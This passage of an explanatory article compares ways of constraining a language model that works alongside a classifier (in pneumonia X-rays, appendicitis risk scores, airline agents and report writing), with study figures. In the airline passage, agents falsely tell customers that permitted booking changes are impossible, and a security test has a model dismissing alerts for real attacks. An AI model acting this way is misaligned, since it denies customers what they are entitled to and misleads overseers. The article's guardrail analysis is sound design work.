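The plausibility check can't catch a value that is wrong but possible. If the language model copies a temperature of 38.9 °C as 36.9 °C, the program accepts it and the fever goes unrecorded. One of the published sample notes gives a count of "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", which is a thousand times too low. It passes the check because 7.7 is normal in the units the program uses.

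The hospitals had released only tables, so the researchers turned each row into sentences and had a language model make them sound natural. They compared a sample of the results with the tables and found errors in about 3% of the facts. Real doctors' notes would probably cause more extraction errors because they contain abbreviations, typing mistakes and passages copied from earlier visits.

The list of variables includes length of hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. Children who have an operation tend to stay longer, so this variable may have revealed some of the diagnoses and made the system look more accurate than it would be in use.

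Preventing the language model from changing the classifier's score preserves the score's calibration, including any errors. ClaMPAPP ranked patients very well in Regensburg, with an AUROC of 0.982, but its risk scores differed from the observed frequencies by about 17 percentage points on average. In Düsseldorf, the AUROC was 0.804 and the average difference was about 10 points. The Düsseldorf scores were too extreme, and the published correction implies that a stated risk of 90% meant roughly 75%. Recalibration cut the average difference to 4 points in Regensburg and 3 in Düsseldorf, but the researchers fitted and tested it on the same patients.

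This design prevents the language model from overruling the classifier, even when doing so would be useful. The list has no field for earlier operations, so if a note mentions that surgeons removed the child's appendix two years ago, the classifier can't use that fact. The language model could mention it in the summary, but Bateni and Abdolali tested only the risk scores.

### Fixed rules for the final decision

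A builder may want the language model to decide most cases but never to make certain mistakes. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement for this called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", in which the language model proposes an answer or action and a rule in code accepts it, refuses it or narrows the options. The catalogue recommends this when people know which outcomes are acceptable but not which one is best. For example, a company may know the most an agent is allowed to refund but not the right refund for each customer.

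The rule has to run in code. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares ways of choosing which scenario in a clinical guideline applies to a patient. A program that executed the guideline's entry rules agreed with the reference answer in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for a language model given the same rules in its prompt. Adding worked examples or instructions to reason step by step did not reliably improve the model's result.

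Many such rules can change a language model's decision in only one direction. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide for developers, has a language model label online comments as safe, needing review, or blocked. If a comment contains an email address, a phone number or a banned word, a program changes the label to blocked. The program can't make a label more lenient, and it keeps the language model's original reasoning so that a person can review the change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) applies the same principle to a language model that evaluates other AI agents. A failed mechanical check overrides the model's approval, but a passed check never overrides its rejection. The paper also lists three kinds of failure for which it has no mechanical check.

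For the X-ray system, a one-way rule could let the language model change "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" but not the reverse, so the model could never dismiss a true case that the classifier had flagged. Whether the rule also blocks useful corrections depends on the decision threshold. In the running example, the score and notes together gave the patient a 43% chance of pneumonia. That is below a threshold of 50%, so the rule would block a useful overrule, but at a threshold of 10% the flag should stand anyway. In the security test with Gemini 4, a similar rule would have kept the alerts for all 12 attacks that the language model dismissed, but also the roughly 44 false alarms that the model removed.

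A rule that only rejects actions can't help when the language model wrongly does nothing. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built an airline's rules into the booking tool its agents used, so that the tool refused any forbidden change. But the agents also told customers that allowed changes couldn't be made, and in those cases they never called the tool. So the researchers had the tool show, with each booking it returned, whether the customer could change it.

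With both measures, the number of airline tasks GPT-4.1 failed because of rule errors stayed at three out of 30, which is too few to judge either measure. An X-ray system needs similar care if the language model decides when to run the classifier, because a rule that protects positive results can't help a patient whose X-ray is never sent to the classifier.

### Inserting the score unchanged

The last limit applies to the report. The application can copy the classifier's score into the text, as it can into the patient's record, but the sentence around the score can still be false, as in "the classifier found no sign of pneumonia (0.82)".

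Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, tested this problem with reports on clinical trials and brain scans. They compared three main methods:

- **Free writing:** the language model received the statistical results and wrote the whole report.
- **Template:** the language model chose which findings and numbers to report, and code inserted them into fixed sentences.
- **Locked claims:** code fixed each finding before the language model wrote anything, including its numbers, its direction and how strongly the report could state it. The language model wrote only the linking text.

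People then checked 120 trial reports per method for reversed findings, such as an increase reported as a decrease. Among the reports that gave a clear direction, 12.0% of the freely written ones reversed it, compared with 14.3% of those from the template and none with locked claims. The template printed its numbers reliably, but the language model still selected what went into it. The locked system made no reversals partly because it received the correct direction and printed it directly.

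Related numbers need to be reported together. In one brain-scan analysis, 10,041 brain connections differed between people with and without obesity, but only 8 still differed after adjustment for body mass index, which the researchers had used to define the two groups. A report that gives only the first number is accurate but misleading, so the locked version gives both and requires cautious wording.

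For the X-ray, code could insert a complete sentence: "The classifier scored pneumonia at 0.82, above its threshold of 0.50." The language model could then explain any disagreement, so useful overrules would still be possible. The builder gives up some flexibility in wording and has to prepare a sentence for every kind of result. The language model can still contradict the inserted sentence in its own text. Brain-scan reports with locked claims still had 0.75 overly strong sentences per report, down from 2.25 with the template. A wrong score also reaches the reader unchanged.

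### Comparing the limits

| Design | What the language model sees | What it may change | Failure blocked | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain band, as in COMPOSER-LLM | Notes of patients with middling scores | Whether those patients trigger an alert, through the signs it finds | Overruling a high-scoring correct result | Confident classifier errors, and bad decisions inside the band |
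| Extraction only, as in ClaMPAPP | The full note, and later the risk score | The classifier's inputs and the written summary | Overruling the risk score | Plausible extraction errors, and facts with no field in the form |
| One-way rule on the decision | All the evidence | The decision, in the permitted direction only | A forbidden change, such as dismissing a positive result | Errors in the permitted direction, and false alarms it can't remove |
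| Locked sentence in the report | The classifier's result and any other evidence | Its own conclusion and the surrounding text | A false statement of the result in the locked sentence | A wrong score, a wrong conclusion or contradictory text |

A builder can combine these limits because they apply at different stages. COMPOSER-LLM uses the first two, since its language model receives only uncertain cases and is used only to find signs. A locked sentence can be added to any of the other designs because it doesn't restrict the decision. Adding a one-way rule to an uncertain band is harder to justify if the rule protects positive results, because COMPOSER-LLM's main benefit came from removing false alarms.
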